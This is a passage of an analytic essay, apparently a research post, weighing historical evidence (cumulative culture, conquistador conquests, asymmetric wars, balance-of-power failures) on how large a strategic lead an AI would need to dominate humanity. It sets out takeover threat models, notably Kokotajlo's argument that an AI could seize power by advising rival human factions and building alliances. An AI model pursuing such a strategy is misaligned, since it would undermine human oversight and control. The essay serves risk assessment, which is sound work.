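Grace argues for the opposite reading by comparing two imaginary people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob, an average American of this century, can summon drinks from across the oceans, as well as furniture, electronics and information. Much of Bob's power came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Without that inheritance, Grace writes, human-level intelligence achieves "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

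Alice and Bob also have different institutions. Alice's best chance to coordinate with strangers might be an occasional meeting of several tribes, whereas Bob has banks and instant messaging. Grace observes that geniuses in Bob's society live much like everyone else. Someone twice as clever as Bob gets a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect an entity somewhat smarter than one person to outdo what a hundred thousand people did together.

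The comparison is persuasive about people, but explaining human dominance over other animals also requires comparing people with another species. A chimpanzee in Bob's house would have the same bank, internet connection and library within reach, but could use almost none of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that power is an individual's ability to use knowledge multiplied by the stock of knowledge around them. Alice has an ability of 2 and a stock of 1, so her power is 2. Bob has an ability of 1 and a stock of 1,000, so his power is 1,000. A chimpanzee with Bob's stock but an ability of 0.001 has a power of 1. Bob's advantage over Alice comes entirely from his larger stock, while his advantage over the chimpanzee comes entirely from his ability. We can't correctly divide Bob's power between the two factors, just as we can't say how much of a field's area is due to its length. The log-odds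 model in the first section leaves out this interaction because it adds skill and resources.

Other species fit the product model fairly well. Grace points out that elephants are much more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them or obviously control more of their environment. Chimpanzees and gorillas are among the most intelligent animals, and they are endangered. Across most of the animal range, extra intelligence seems to bring little dominance, but somewhere between apes and humans it began to bring a great deal. Nobody knows whether another such jump exists above the human level.

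### Knowledge that nobody could invent alone

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study how culture evolves, had already based a theory of human success on a similar point. They attribute that success to cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that grow over generations as people copy and improve on what others did. They accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning and at understanding causes and other minds. But they argue that nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one difficult habitat.

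Their main example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada. To survive a winter there, a person needed a tailored caribou-skin parka, five layers of footwear, a snow house with a heat-saving entrance tunnel, and a lamp that burned seal fat. Seal hunters found breathing holes under the snow, probed the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler, and waited, sometimes for hours, for a seal to move a tethered bit of down. The local driftwood made poor bows, so bowmakers lashed a web of sinew to the back of the bow, the side that stretches when it bends.

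Sir John Franklin's British expedition became trapped in the ice off King William Island, in the Arctic, in 1846. Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, and the name of the main harbour means "lots of fat". The crew had a large library and had set out with three years of food, but they all died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the local Inuit how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and brought his crew home. The sailors had the same kind of brain as the Inuit, so Boyd and colleagues treat the two expeditions as a natural experiment on the value of knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six.

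The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better case, because the people and the place stayed the same while knowledge was lost and then recovered. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable members of this isolated group, which buried people with their possessions. The survivors had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They remembered these tools but could not recreate them, and their numbers fell. About forty years later, migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population grew.

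Boyd and colleagues show that copying would not make a population better adapted if it only spared people the effort of working things out. Suppose the right way to hunt is worth 10 units and working it out uses up 2, so a person who works it out is left with 8. A copier skips that effort, does better, and has more children, who also copy. As copiers become common, more of them copy other copiers, and because conditions change, more of what they copy is out of date. Copying stops spreading when copied methods are right only 80% of the time, because copiers then average 8 units too, which is what everyone would average if nobody copied.

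Culture raises the average only if it also helps people find better methods. It can do this by giving them something good to start from. A small random change to a decent bow improves it about half the time, while a large one usually makes it worse. People who inherit a good bow can therefore keep improving it with little effort, unlike people who start from nothing. People can also find better methods by copying whoever is most successful, even if they don't know why that person succeeds.

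The improvements can even be accidental. When guns reached West Greenland, hunters could not use them from kayaks, which veered off course while the hunter took aim. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer fastened a wooden plate to the stern of his kayak to imitate a European ship's rudder. It was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him anyway, but they were so embarrassed by their crude versions that they hid them below the waterline. The hidden plates turned out to steady the kayak well enough for shooting, and other hunters refined them into a proper keel over the next fifty years.

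An experiment with 140 university students in France reproduced this kind of progress in a laboratory. Each student had five attempts to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. The students worked in chains of five, and everyone after the first saw the previous student's last two settings and their speeds. In 14 of the 28 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. The students' understanding did not improve along with the speed. When each was asked ten questions about which of two wheels would be faster, the average score was 4.6 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth.

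In the other 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. This had no noticeable effect on how quickly speeds improved. Only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that covered both factors that mattered, the distance of the weights from the axle and the wheel's centre of mass. Students whose inherited theory covered only one factor mostly tried wheels that fitted it and learned less about the other.

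The experiment is convincing about wheels, but its conditions made learning easy. Only two variables mattered, the students had reasonable hunches about which settings to try, and every attempt produced an exact score within a minute at no risk, much as a simulator would. A ruler deciding whether to start a war gets few attempts and ambiguous results, and the opponent will have changed by the next war. States do learn some strategic lessons, as the decline of great-power war suggests, but copying the successful should improve kayaks much faster than foreign policy. This difference may be why humans have such powerful technology and still misjudge their wars. It supports the view that weak human strategy raises the bar for AI, because it explains how humans could dominate other animals and remain mediocre strategists.

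### What toddlers can do that apes can't

If culture made humans powerful, we still need to explain why only humans have so much of it. People may be more intelligent in general, or they may have a special talent for learning from each other. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared the two explanations by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but had not been to school.

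Ten of the tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, telling which of two amounts was larger, and using a stick to reach something. The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of these right, and the orangutans about 59%. The other six tasks were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze, and recognising what a person was trying and failing to do. The children got about 74% of these right, and both kinds of ape got between 33% and 36%. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both sets.

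The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them, so the result does not show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees reason equally well about objects. Herrmann and colleagues think the later gap comes largely from what children absorb from other people, but the experiment doesn't test that. It therefore only partly supports the view in *Limits to Learning* that the individual difference is "small to none". The social tasks may have favoured the children, because a human ran them all. But the apes had grown up in close contact with people, so they too had years of access to human teachers.

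The result also makes it harder to separate culture from strategic skill. People who can tell what others want and can communicate a plan are better able to learn from others and to outmanoeuvre them. If these social abilities made cumulative culture possible, then human culture arose partly from abilities that strategy also requires.

### Does a larger population help?

Henrich has also proposed a reason why numbers should matter. In his 2004 model, learners try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most of them fall short, but a few do better than the original, and a larger group is more likely to contain one of those few. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2016 defence of this work, give the model in a form that also allows for children who copy only their parents:

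change in average skill per generation = p × (β(ε + ln N) − α)

N is the number of people among whom skills can spread, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. The constant ε is about 0.58, and p is the share of learning that comes from the most skilled person. The rest comes from parents.

If α is 7 times β, the group improves only if it has more than about 620 members, and a group of 400 slowly gets worse. For a harder skill, with α at 8 times β, the threshold rises to about 1,700. Even in this model, the one best known for emphasizing numbers, the result depends partly on individual ability. Learners who copied more accurately would have a smaller α, and lowering α by one β has the same effect as multiplying the population by 2.7.

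In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and gathering tools of ten groups of Pacific islanders at about the time of early European contact. Islands suit this comparison because the sea limits contact between groups, and such contact is hard to measure on a continent. As the science writer Matt Ridley describes the scoring, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one unit, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16. Islands with larger populations, such as Hawaii with 275,000 people, had more tools and more complicated ones.

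Ten groups is a small sample, but a larger one gives a similar result. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* covers 40 small-scale societies that produced their own food. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of tool parts. The risk of food running out, a rival explanation, explained no significant further variation.

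The evidence that larger populations develop more complex tools is weaker for hunter-gatherers. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Only two, covering Pacific islanders and food producers, supported the theory. Most of the others linked complex tools to environmental risk instead. Specialization could explain even the two positive results, because larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time carpenter makes better things than someone who also has to fish. *Expanding the causal menu*, a later review, also reports that risk predicts hunter-gatherers' tools better than population density does.

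Vaesen and colleagues also object to the model itself. They argue that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that a group whose skill declines might keep its nets and practise more or accept a smaller catch, rather than switch to something simpler. They also dispute the case that inspired the model, Henrich's claim that Tasmania lost technology because rising seas isolated it from mainland Australia. Tasmanians are known to have stopped making only one kind of artefact, the bone point, which is a broken bone rubbed sharp. They kept making baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make.

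Henrich and colleagues reply that the objection about parents holds only if people never learn from the most skilled. If they do so even a tenth of the time, skill changes at a tenth of the speed, but the population threshold is the same. They cite evidence that children start by copying their parents and later switch to better models, especially for skills in which people differ a lot, such as hunting. They also argue that the negative studies counted the wrong population, since a band of fifty that trades and marries with its neighbours is part of a much larger pool of learners. They leave the case of Tasmania to a separate paper.

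The reply about contact between groups is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a disappointing result can always be attributed to unmeasured contact. Laboratory tests don't settle the matter either. Several have found that larger groups build up more skill, but in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people who could copy from only one earlier maker of paper planes improved over the generations, while people who could copy from two or four did not, perhaps because they had too many designs to keep in mind.

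The evidence that larger populations produce more complex technology is mixed, though it is better for farmers than for hunter-gatherers. The evidence that people depend on inherited knowledge is much stronger, and would remain so even if Henrich's model were wrong. The Polar Inuit, for example, needed the accumulated work of many generations.

### Reasoning faster than prey can evolve

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a larger role in *The cognitive niche* (2010). Most food is part of another organism, and organisms evolve defences against being eaten, such as speed or armour in animals and poisons in plants. The animals that eat them evolve ways around these defences over many generations. Humans can reason about causes, so they can invent a trap, a weapon or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime. Their prey can respond only by evolving, which gives humans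 what Pinker calls "a tremendous advantage in evolutionary arms races".

He illustrates this with an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon, as the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon recorded it. The hunters recognized an occupied burrow by a particular cloud of insects at its entrance. They filled it with smoke, sealed the other exits and listened at the ground for movement. After digging several holes without success, one of them tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it, while the others followed the sound from above. They dug at that spot and found the armadillo. The hunters had learned some of these techniques from earlier generations and improvised the rest.

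Boyd and colleagues wrote *The cultural niche* partly as a reply to the view that improvisation explains human success. If it did, they argue, Franklin's men should have been able to improvise. They also describe practices that work even though the people who follow them don't know why. Fijian women, for example, avoid certain fish during pregnancy, which protects them from toxins, but they give other reasons for the taboo.

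Pinker and Boyd and colleagues disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Pinker's account of the human niche includes cooperation and language as well as reasoning, and he too credits parkas and harpoons for the Inuit's success in the Arctic. Boyd and colleagues accept that causal understanding helps people know what to copy. The two sides differ mainly over whether improvements typically come from insight or from selective copying. This probably varies, since the knotted vine looks like a product of insight while the hidden kayak keel was mostly luck.

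Prehistoric hunters probably drove many species of large animals to extinction when they first entered new regions, long before there were cities, armies or states. Even when farming began, the world probably had only a few million people. Pinker's argument can explain these early extinctions, but numbers and institutions can't. Large populations and institutions made human control far more complete, but they resulted largely from an advantage humans already had. The pattern of extinctions also fits his idea of an arms race. Africa, where animals had evolved alongside human hunters, lost a smaller share of its large mammals than Australia or the Americas, though changes in climate may have played a part.

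Modern institutions don't come naturally to the people who run them. Pinker argues that human social instincts are suited to dealing with kin, allies and dominant individuals, so people left to themselves bring nepotism and deference into organisations that work badly with either. Peer review and accounting had to be invented and taught, like the kayak, so they are as much a product of inherited knowledge as of individual skill.

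### Small leads and rivals who respond

Skill and culture probably also shaped each other. *The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that advanced human thinking evolved because humans depended on culture, since people who relied on shared knowledge gained more from being good at sharing it. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025), in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*, point out that living in groups can reduce an animal's need for intelligence as well as increase it. But if better learners built up more culture, and more culture favoured better learners, then the evolutionary record contains no period in which one grew while the other stood still. In cases such as the Polar Inuit, knowledge changed without a change in brains. The closest thing to the opposite case is an ape raised by people, which does not become a member of human society.

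Humans were much better at strategy than the animals they displaced, though they may be poor strategists compared with the best possible one. Even toddlers are far ahead of apes at reading intentions and communicating, and a band of adult hunters could agree on an ambush for the following day, assign positions and change the plan if the herd moved. This counts against one argument for a low bar, which was that humans may have been only slightly better at strategy than those animals.

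The animals were also unusually helpless opponents. Individual animals can learn to fear people, but no herd studies human hunting methods and prepares a defence, or forms an alliance with other herds. Against such an opponent, even a tiny advantage becomes overwhelming if it lasts. Hunting that shrinks a herd of one million by 1% a year would leave about 40 animals after a thousand years. If the herd could work out the cause and stop the decline within ten years, it would lose less than 10% of its members. Humans facing an AI could notice that they were losing, copy whatever was working against them, and change the rules.

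The animal case therefore doesn't fully support either reading. Humans had a large lead over other animals, so their dominance doesn't show that a small lead can be decisive, as the argument for a lower bar requires. The argument for a higher bar assumes that culture is separate from skill, so that a more skilled AI would still lack what made humans dominant. But humans could build up culture only because they could learn, teach and cooperate, and an AI that was good at those things might build up knowledge too. Grace's comparison is still a strong reason to doubt that one somewhat cleverer mind, working alone, could match what a whole society has accumulated.

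Neanderthals would make a better test if we knew more about them. They had brains about as large as ours, made good stone tools and could presumably plan a hunt, yet they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans spread into Europe. If they disappeared because modern humans were slightly better at planning, that would be evidence that the bar for strategic dominance is low. But modern humans may instead have had larger groups and wider contacts, or Neanderthals may already have been too few to survive bad luck. Some Neanderthals also had children with the newcomers. Archaeologists can't yet separate these explanations, so most of our evidence about how much a small advantage in planning matters against a thinking opponent has to come from contests between people.

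## Have small groups with slightly better strategy beaten much larger powers?

No group of people can lead another in strategic skill by nearly as much as humans lead other animals. If a small group with a slight lead has still conquered a much larger power, a slight lead can matter a great deal, and the bar for AI strategic dominance may be low. The usual examples are Spanish and Portuguese expeditions of the early sixteenth century. Kokotajlo (2020), writing for the research group AI Impacts, uses three of them to argue that an AI could take over much of the world without an enormous advantage.

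### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. On his way there, Cortés fought some local peoples and allied with others. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him warily. Cortés took him hostage and ruled the city through him. He had no permission from his superiors for any of this, and the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of his own to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men in the capital, marched to the coast, beat the newcomers in a surprise attack and enlisted the survivors.

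By the time Cortés returned, the city was turning against the Spaniards. In mid-1520 they fought their way out by night with heavy losses and took refuge in Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state hostile to the Aztecs. From there he raised a general revolt while smallpox swept through the region. When the final assault on Tenochtitlan began in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. They defeated an Aztec force of between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors.

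Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec one, but it had just been through an epidemic and a civil war between two brothers. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro, who ambushed his retinue, captured him, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. With the help of some Inca generals, Pizarro took the capital, Cuzco, and installed a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco escaped and led a revolt that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco. The Spanish did not control the whole region until 1572.

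In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king form a plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he did not benefit from an epidemic among his opponents. They already knew about gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. Even so, Portugal soon held ports from the Persian Gulf to the Malay Peninsula.

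### Experience as the missing factor

Kokotajlo gives technology part of the credit, but he thinks the Europeans' advantage in weapons was too small to explain so much. In a talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Their guns took about two minutes to reload. In his essay, he imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and leaving. Those warriors would have known the country far better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts they would have taken over Mexico.

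He therefore adds a second cause, better strategy and diplomacy. The invaders judged well which promises they could break, which outrages local people would tolerate and whom they could persuade to join them. He attributes this skill to experience, because it would be a strange coincidence if three commanders of rare natural talent had come from one corner of Europe. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. Pizarro could also learn from what Cortés had done, while the Incas apparently had no idea what had happened to the Aztecs.

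Kokotajlo concludes that, to take over, an AI would need to be about as cunning relative to its opponents as Cortés was relative to his. It would not need miraculous technology or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. It could start with few resources and little knowledge, as Cortés did, and perhaps work by advising one human faction against another. Several AIs could even compete with each other and still displace humans, just as the conquistadors fought among themselves throughout and still won. In his talk, he describes a takeover as a diplomatic process in which a group wins one fight, gains allies and uses them in the next, so it never has to defeat everybody at once.

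He adds that if the conquistadors had no lead in cunning, his conclusion would be even stronger. That holds for the claim that a small force can take over a large region, but not for the claim that a small lead in strategy is enough. If Cortés was no better a strategist than Moctezuma, something else won the war, and an AI whose only advantage was strategy might not have it.

Experience also differs from intelligence. Knowledge of how to seize a foreign ruler is passed down, much like knowledge of how to hunt seals, and Franklin's sailors starved because they didn't know how to hunt seals, though they were intelligent. Kokotajlo accepts that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might bring the same benefit. An AI could read every surviving account of Cortés's campaign, but the people it was trying to deceive could read them too.

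### Disease, civil war and allies with their own aims

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. In response, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". After reading three long history books on the subject, he withdrew the limit and wrote that his original claims had been correct.

The timing in Mexico gives him some support. Cortés had already taken Moctezuma hostage before smallpox reached the Aztecs in 1520, and the disease killed his local allies as well as his enemies. Deaths alone could not have evened the numbers in Peru either. If the Inca empire had ten million people and lost nine million, it would still have had about 6,000 people for each of Pizarro's men.

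But population losses understate how much an epidemic damages a government. Smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor within months. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed both the previous emperor and his chosen heir, and two other sons then fought over the throne. Most adult Spaniards had already survived smallpox as children, so the disease didn't break their chain of command as it did others'. Civil wars are common enough that Pizarro's opportunity wasn't extraordinary, but without one he would have faced a united army under an undisputed ruler. Kokotajlo's first view, that the conquests needed some kind of disruption, seems better than his second.

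Local allies matter more to the explanation. By Kokotajlo's own estimate, they made up 98% of Cortés's army. The two sides were roughly similar in size in the final assault, and Cortés also had the cannons, so the siege of Tenochtitlan was not a victory of a few over many. The puzzle is how a few hundred foreigners came to lead one of two huge armies.

One reader of Kokotajlo's talk answered by citing the historian Matthew Restall's book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. The peoples of Mexico were rivals looking for allies of their own, especially against whichever local power was strongest. Tlaxcala used a small number of well-armed Spaniards to destroy an old enemy, and its people were treated better than their neighbours afterwards. For a while, Tlaxcala's strategy succeeded as much as Cortés's did.

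In the longer run the Spaniards broke their treaties and ruled their allies too. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler ever exploited the quarrels among the Spaniards to end up in control instead. He thinks cunning explains only a small part of this. Geography probably explains more. Defeated Spaniards could retreat to the Caribbean, and others could try again, but no Aztec victory could end the threat from Spain. The allies may also have been slow to notice that they had lost power, because the conquerors at first left most local rulers and systems of tribute in place.

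### Portuguese power in Asia

Albuquerque matters most to the argument because neither plague nor civil war explains his success. Historians give a more modest account of what he achieved. He took Goa in 1510, Melaka in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515 (de Jesus, 2021, *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*). Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but his attack on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed that year.

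The Portuguese had a real advantage at sea because their ships could carry and fire heavy guns, and few Asian states had a comparable navy. Experience helped on land too. In 1512 Albuquerque used trained formations of pikemen and gunners, a method he had taken from veterans of the wars in Italy, to drive an enemy army from the fields around a fort near Goa. But de Jesus finds little general superiority on land, and from the 1520s rivals were catching up. Chinese forces copied captured Portuguese guns and used them to defeat a Portuguese fleet in 1522.

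The Portuguese were strong only near their ships, and both commanders in a 1547 confrontation understood this. The Portuguese governor, João de Castro, sailed to Broach in Gujarat with about 1,800 men and faced about 5,000 Gujaratis. They withdrew to draw him away from his boats, but he saw the trap and returned to the landing place, where they declined to attack him.

De Jesus also gives a reason to distrust the most dramatic numbers. Some chroniclers wrote that as few as a hundred Portuguese defended Cochin against 80,000 attackers in 1504. He puts the attackers at 5,000 at most, against about 130 Portuguese and Cochin's own small army. By his figures, the attackers outnumbered the Portuguese by less than 40 to 1, rather than 800 to 1, even before counting the local defenders. Figures from Mexico and Peru, many of which also come from the winning side, need similar caution.

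The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no military edge over Asian powers before the Industrial Revolution, and that where gaps did exist they usually closed quickly. According to Times Higher Education's review of the book, European trading rights in Asia and Africa depended largely on the goodwill of powerful local rulers. Sharman treats the Americas as the great exception, but according to New York Journal of Books' review, he credits the victories there to local alliances and disease, not to better weapons. De Jesus thinks Sharman underrates European tactics, but agrees that the Portuguese succeeded by holding strong points on the coast while the states around them were divided.

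The Portuguese could seize ports and disrupt shipping, but they had very little control over what happened inside Gujarat, let alone in the Mughal empire or China. So the one conquest that wasn't helped by an epidemic fell well short of strategic dominance.

De Jesus warns that the Spanish campaigns in the Americas are of little use for understanding the Portuguese in Asia, because the conditions were so different. But that difference helps in judging the return to skill, because Spain and Portugal were neighbours that sent out expeditions in the same decades, with similar weapons and experience. The Spanish won empires against opponents who had never seen horses or guns and were suffering new diseases, while the Portuguese won a string of ports against opponents who had guns and no new disease.

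### Expeditions that failed

Successful conquerors become famous, while most failures disappear from popular history, so a search for cases will make success look more likely than it was. Kokotajlo replies that three such conquests from one small region in one generation cannot be a coincidence. He at first knew only about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, and then found Albuquerque. He deserves some credit for the prediction, but a search for great conquerors is unlikely to turn up failed expeditions.

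When a listener asked about failures, Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of hunger or something similar. He said Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same. His better argument is that these parties never met a great empire. The two largest empires in the Americas, the Aztec and the Inca, both fell.

Two successes in two attempts are weak evidence about the odds of such a conquest succeeding. If each had a one-in-three chance, both would succeed one time in nine. The attempts were also not independent, since Pizarro could copy Cortés.

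Smaller and less centralised opponents often resisted the Spanish for longer than the Aztec and Inca empires did. The Spanish began invading the Maya lands of Yucatán in 1527, but the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia in 1553 and stayed largely independent until the nineteenth century. Neither people had an emperor whom an invader could capture and rule through. The Aztec and Inca empires each had a single ruler to seize, and discontented subjects and rivals to recruit, and that combination may have made them unusually easy to take over.

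### How often weaker sides win wars

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, found that the weaker side won nearly 30% of wars between 1800 and 1998 in which its opponent was at least five times as powerful. He measured power by multiplying population by armed forces, and halved the stronger side's figure before applying this threshold because big powers have commitments elsewhere. Counting wars this way avoids choosing cases for their drama.

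The threshold is less lopsided than it sounds because the measure multiplies population by number of soldiers. A state with 3.2 times as many of each passes it. The United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its forces, a ratio of about 50 to 1 on this measure. Arreguín-Toft also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, so in some of the weaker side's victories it had only avoided defeat.

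He argues that the combination of the two sides' strategies matters more than either strategy alone. A direct approach aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by attacking its army. An indirect approach targets the enemy's will to fight, through guerrilla war or through attacks on civilians, which he calls barbarism. When both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the stronger side's advantage in resources. When they use opposite approaches, the war drags on until the stronger state's public or elite loses patience.

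| Stronger side | Weaker side | Expected winner | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the army | Defends with an army | Stronger | Large battles in Vietnam, 1965–69 |
| Attacks the army | Fights as guerrillas | Weaker | American search-and-destroy missions in South Vietnam |
| Attacks civilians or morale | Defends with an army | Weaker | American bombing of North Vietnam, 1965–68 |
| Attacks civilians or their refuges | Fights as guerrillas | Stronger | Russian conquest of the Caucasus, 1830–59 |

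In the Caucasus, the Russians made little progress against fighters who struck from the forests of Chechnya and vanished. The Russians eventually cut down most of the forest, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed the mountain strongholds.

The results fit the theory fairly well. The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but only 37% of those in which they used opposite ones. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years against 2.7. In terms of the first section's model, going from the same approach to opposite ones lowers the stronger side's log-odds of winning by about 1.7 units. That model's invented resource handicap was 2 units, so a good choice of strategy could offset most of a disadvantage of that size.

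Some of this is surely strategic skill. North Vietnam's leaders studied their defeats in large battles, concluded that American firepower would usually win them, and shifted more of their effort to guerrilla war. But guerrillas also need resources: mountains, forests or a friendly border, and a population that will feed and hide them. An army trained and equipped for one kind of war can't easily switch to another, however clever its generals are.

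Mismatched strategies were also uncommon, occurring in only about 22 of the 170 wars in Arreguín-Toft's breakdown by period, although their share rose from 6% before 1850 to 22% after 1950. His percentages imply that the weaker side won about 50 of the 170 wars, and that roughly 36 of those wins came when strategies matched, where his theory favours the stronger side. So the pairing of strategies changes the odds a great deal but doesn't explain most upsets.

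More importantly for the bar for AI dominance, the weaker side was usually the defender, and it succeeded when the stronger side gave up and went home. North Vietnam gained no power over how Americans ran the United States. These wars are good evidence that great resources do not guarantee dominance over a determined opponent, which would apply to a powerful AI as well as a powerful state. But they are poor evidence that a clever party with few resources can come to dominate a strong one. Arreguín-Toft also argues that guerrilla war works only if the attacker shows some restraint towards civilians, so people could not rely on it against every kind of AI.

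### Why rivals often fail to unite

A small power that grows by conquest should eventually alarm its neighbours into combining against it. This often happened in modern Europe, as the systemic wars on Lebow's list illustrate and Levy and Thompson (2010) confirm in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*. Over the five centuries they studied, coalitions against the leading sea power were much rarer, and states more often allied with it than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory.

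The European pattern also looks unusual beside older history. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) examined whether rivals generally stop a state approaching hegemony, meaning control over the foreign policy of most others. The companion book by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), *The Balance of Power in World History*, has eight case studies, including Assyria, Rome, ancient India, ancient China and the Americas before and after Columbus. Rivals sometimes formed alliances or copied the leading state's methods, but across the case studies the outcome "over and over again is hegemony". The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory* and concluded that the evidence ruled out the stronger versions of the theory.

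Kaufman and colleagues describe several reasons why states fail to stop a conqueror. One is that every state benefits when a conqueror is stopped, even if it did nothing to help. Suppose ten states would each lose 3 units if a conqueror succeeded, and stopping it would use up 9. Together they would save 30, but no state would give up 9 to save 3, so each waits for the others. A conqueror can also buy off some rivals with a share of the gains. And states may be unsure who the real threat is, and help one power rise by resisting another. Tlaxcala made this mistake when it joined a few hundred Spaniards against the Aztecs, whose power it already knew and feared.

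Nevertheless, a system of states can usually end in hegemony even though most bids for it fail. Seven large states fought for control of ancient China, and by 221 BCE one of them, Qin, had conquered the other six. A state picked at random at the start had only a one in seven chance of winning, and Qin was itself a large power with a large army. The record of failed coalitions gives us less reason to expect that humanity would naturally unite against an AI that was gaining power, but it doesn't show that the AI would need only slightly better strategy to win.

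### How large a lead did the conquerors need?

The conquests don't show whether dominance comes mostly from skill (Reading A in the first section) or mostly from resources (Reading B). By 1521 Cortés had resources to match the Aztecs', so he could have won the siege without being more skilled. Any advantage in skill must have mattered earlier, when he had a few hundred men and was choosing whom to fight, befriend and kidnap. Likewise, any such advantage for Pizarro must have mattered in his first months in Peru.

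The Spaniards' strategic lead at that stage was probably no greater than the difference between experienced and inexperienced people of equal intelligence. That is tiny compared with the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which supports a low bar for AI strategic dominance. The lead was also temporary. Manco Inca, who had watched the Spaniards at close quarters, was destroying their relief columns by 1536, four years after Pizarro arrived. But by then the Spaniards held the capital and had local allies, so he had learned how to fight them too late.

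A small lead was enough when the opponents were divided and the newcomers could find local partners and used methods so unfamiliar that they could secure a strong position before anyone worked out a defence. The conquests support a low bar for AI dominance only under those conditions. Human societies are nearly always divided, and an AI with something to offer would probably find partners. It is harder to say whether people would recognise its methods in time. The Aztecs had good scouts who reported on Cortés from the day he landed, yet Moctezuma still let him into the city. An AI that relied on methods people already understood would be closer to Albuquerque's position. It could take and hold particular strong points, but its rivals would soon learn to copy it.

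## Do the most intelligent people hold the most power?

Conquests are rare, but people in every society compete for high positions, and some countries have records of the winners' intelligence test scores. Sceptics of AI dominance argue that if intelligence brought power, the most intelligent people would be in charge. Barak and Edelman write that if the ability to process information were the key to leading companies and countries, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of test scores, about three standard deviations above the average. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread, equal to 15 points on most IQ tests.) They find that leaders score above average but far below that level.

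### Swedish conscripts

Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, matched Swedish politicians to the results of tests that the armed forces gave to about 90% of men born between 1951 and 1980, usually at 18. A written test covered problem solving, induction, and numerical, verbal, spatial and technical comprehension. Better results led to more rewarding postings, so the men had a reason to try. Psychologists then interviewed those who scored 5 or more and rated their leadership ability, based on traits such as social maturity, persistence and emotional stability.

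Both scores run from 1 to 9. On the cognitive scale, the middle 20% of men get a 5, the next 17% get a 6, the next 12% a 7, the next 7% an 8, and the top 4% a 9. Each point is half a standard deviation, so a score of 7 equals an IQ of about 115. The table shows averages for 2011.

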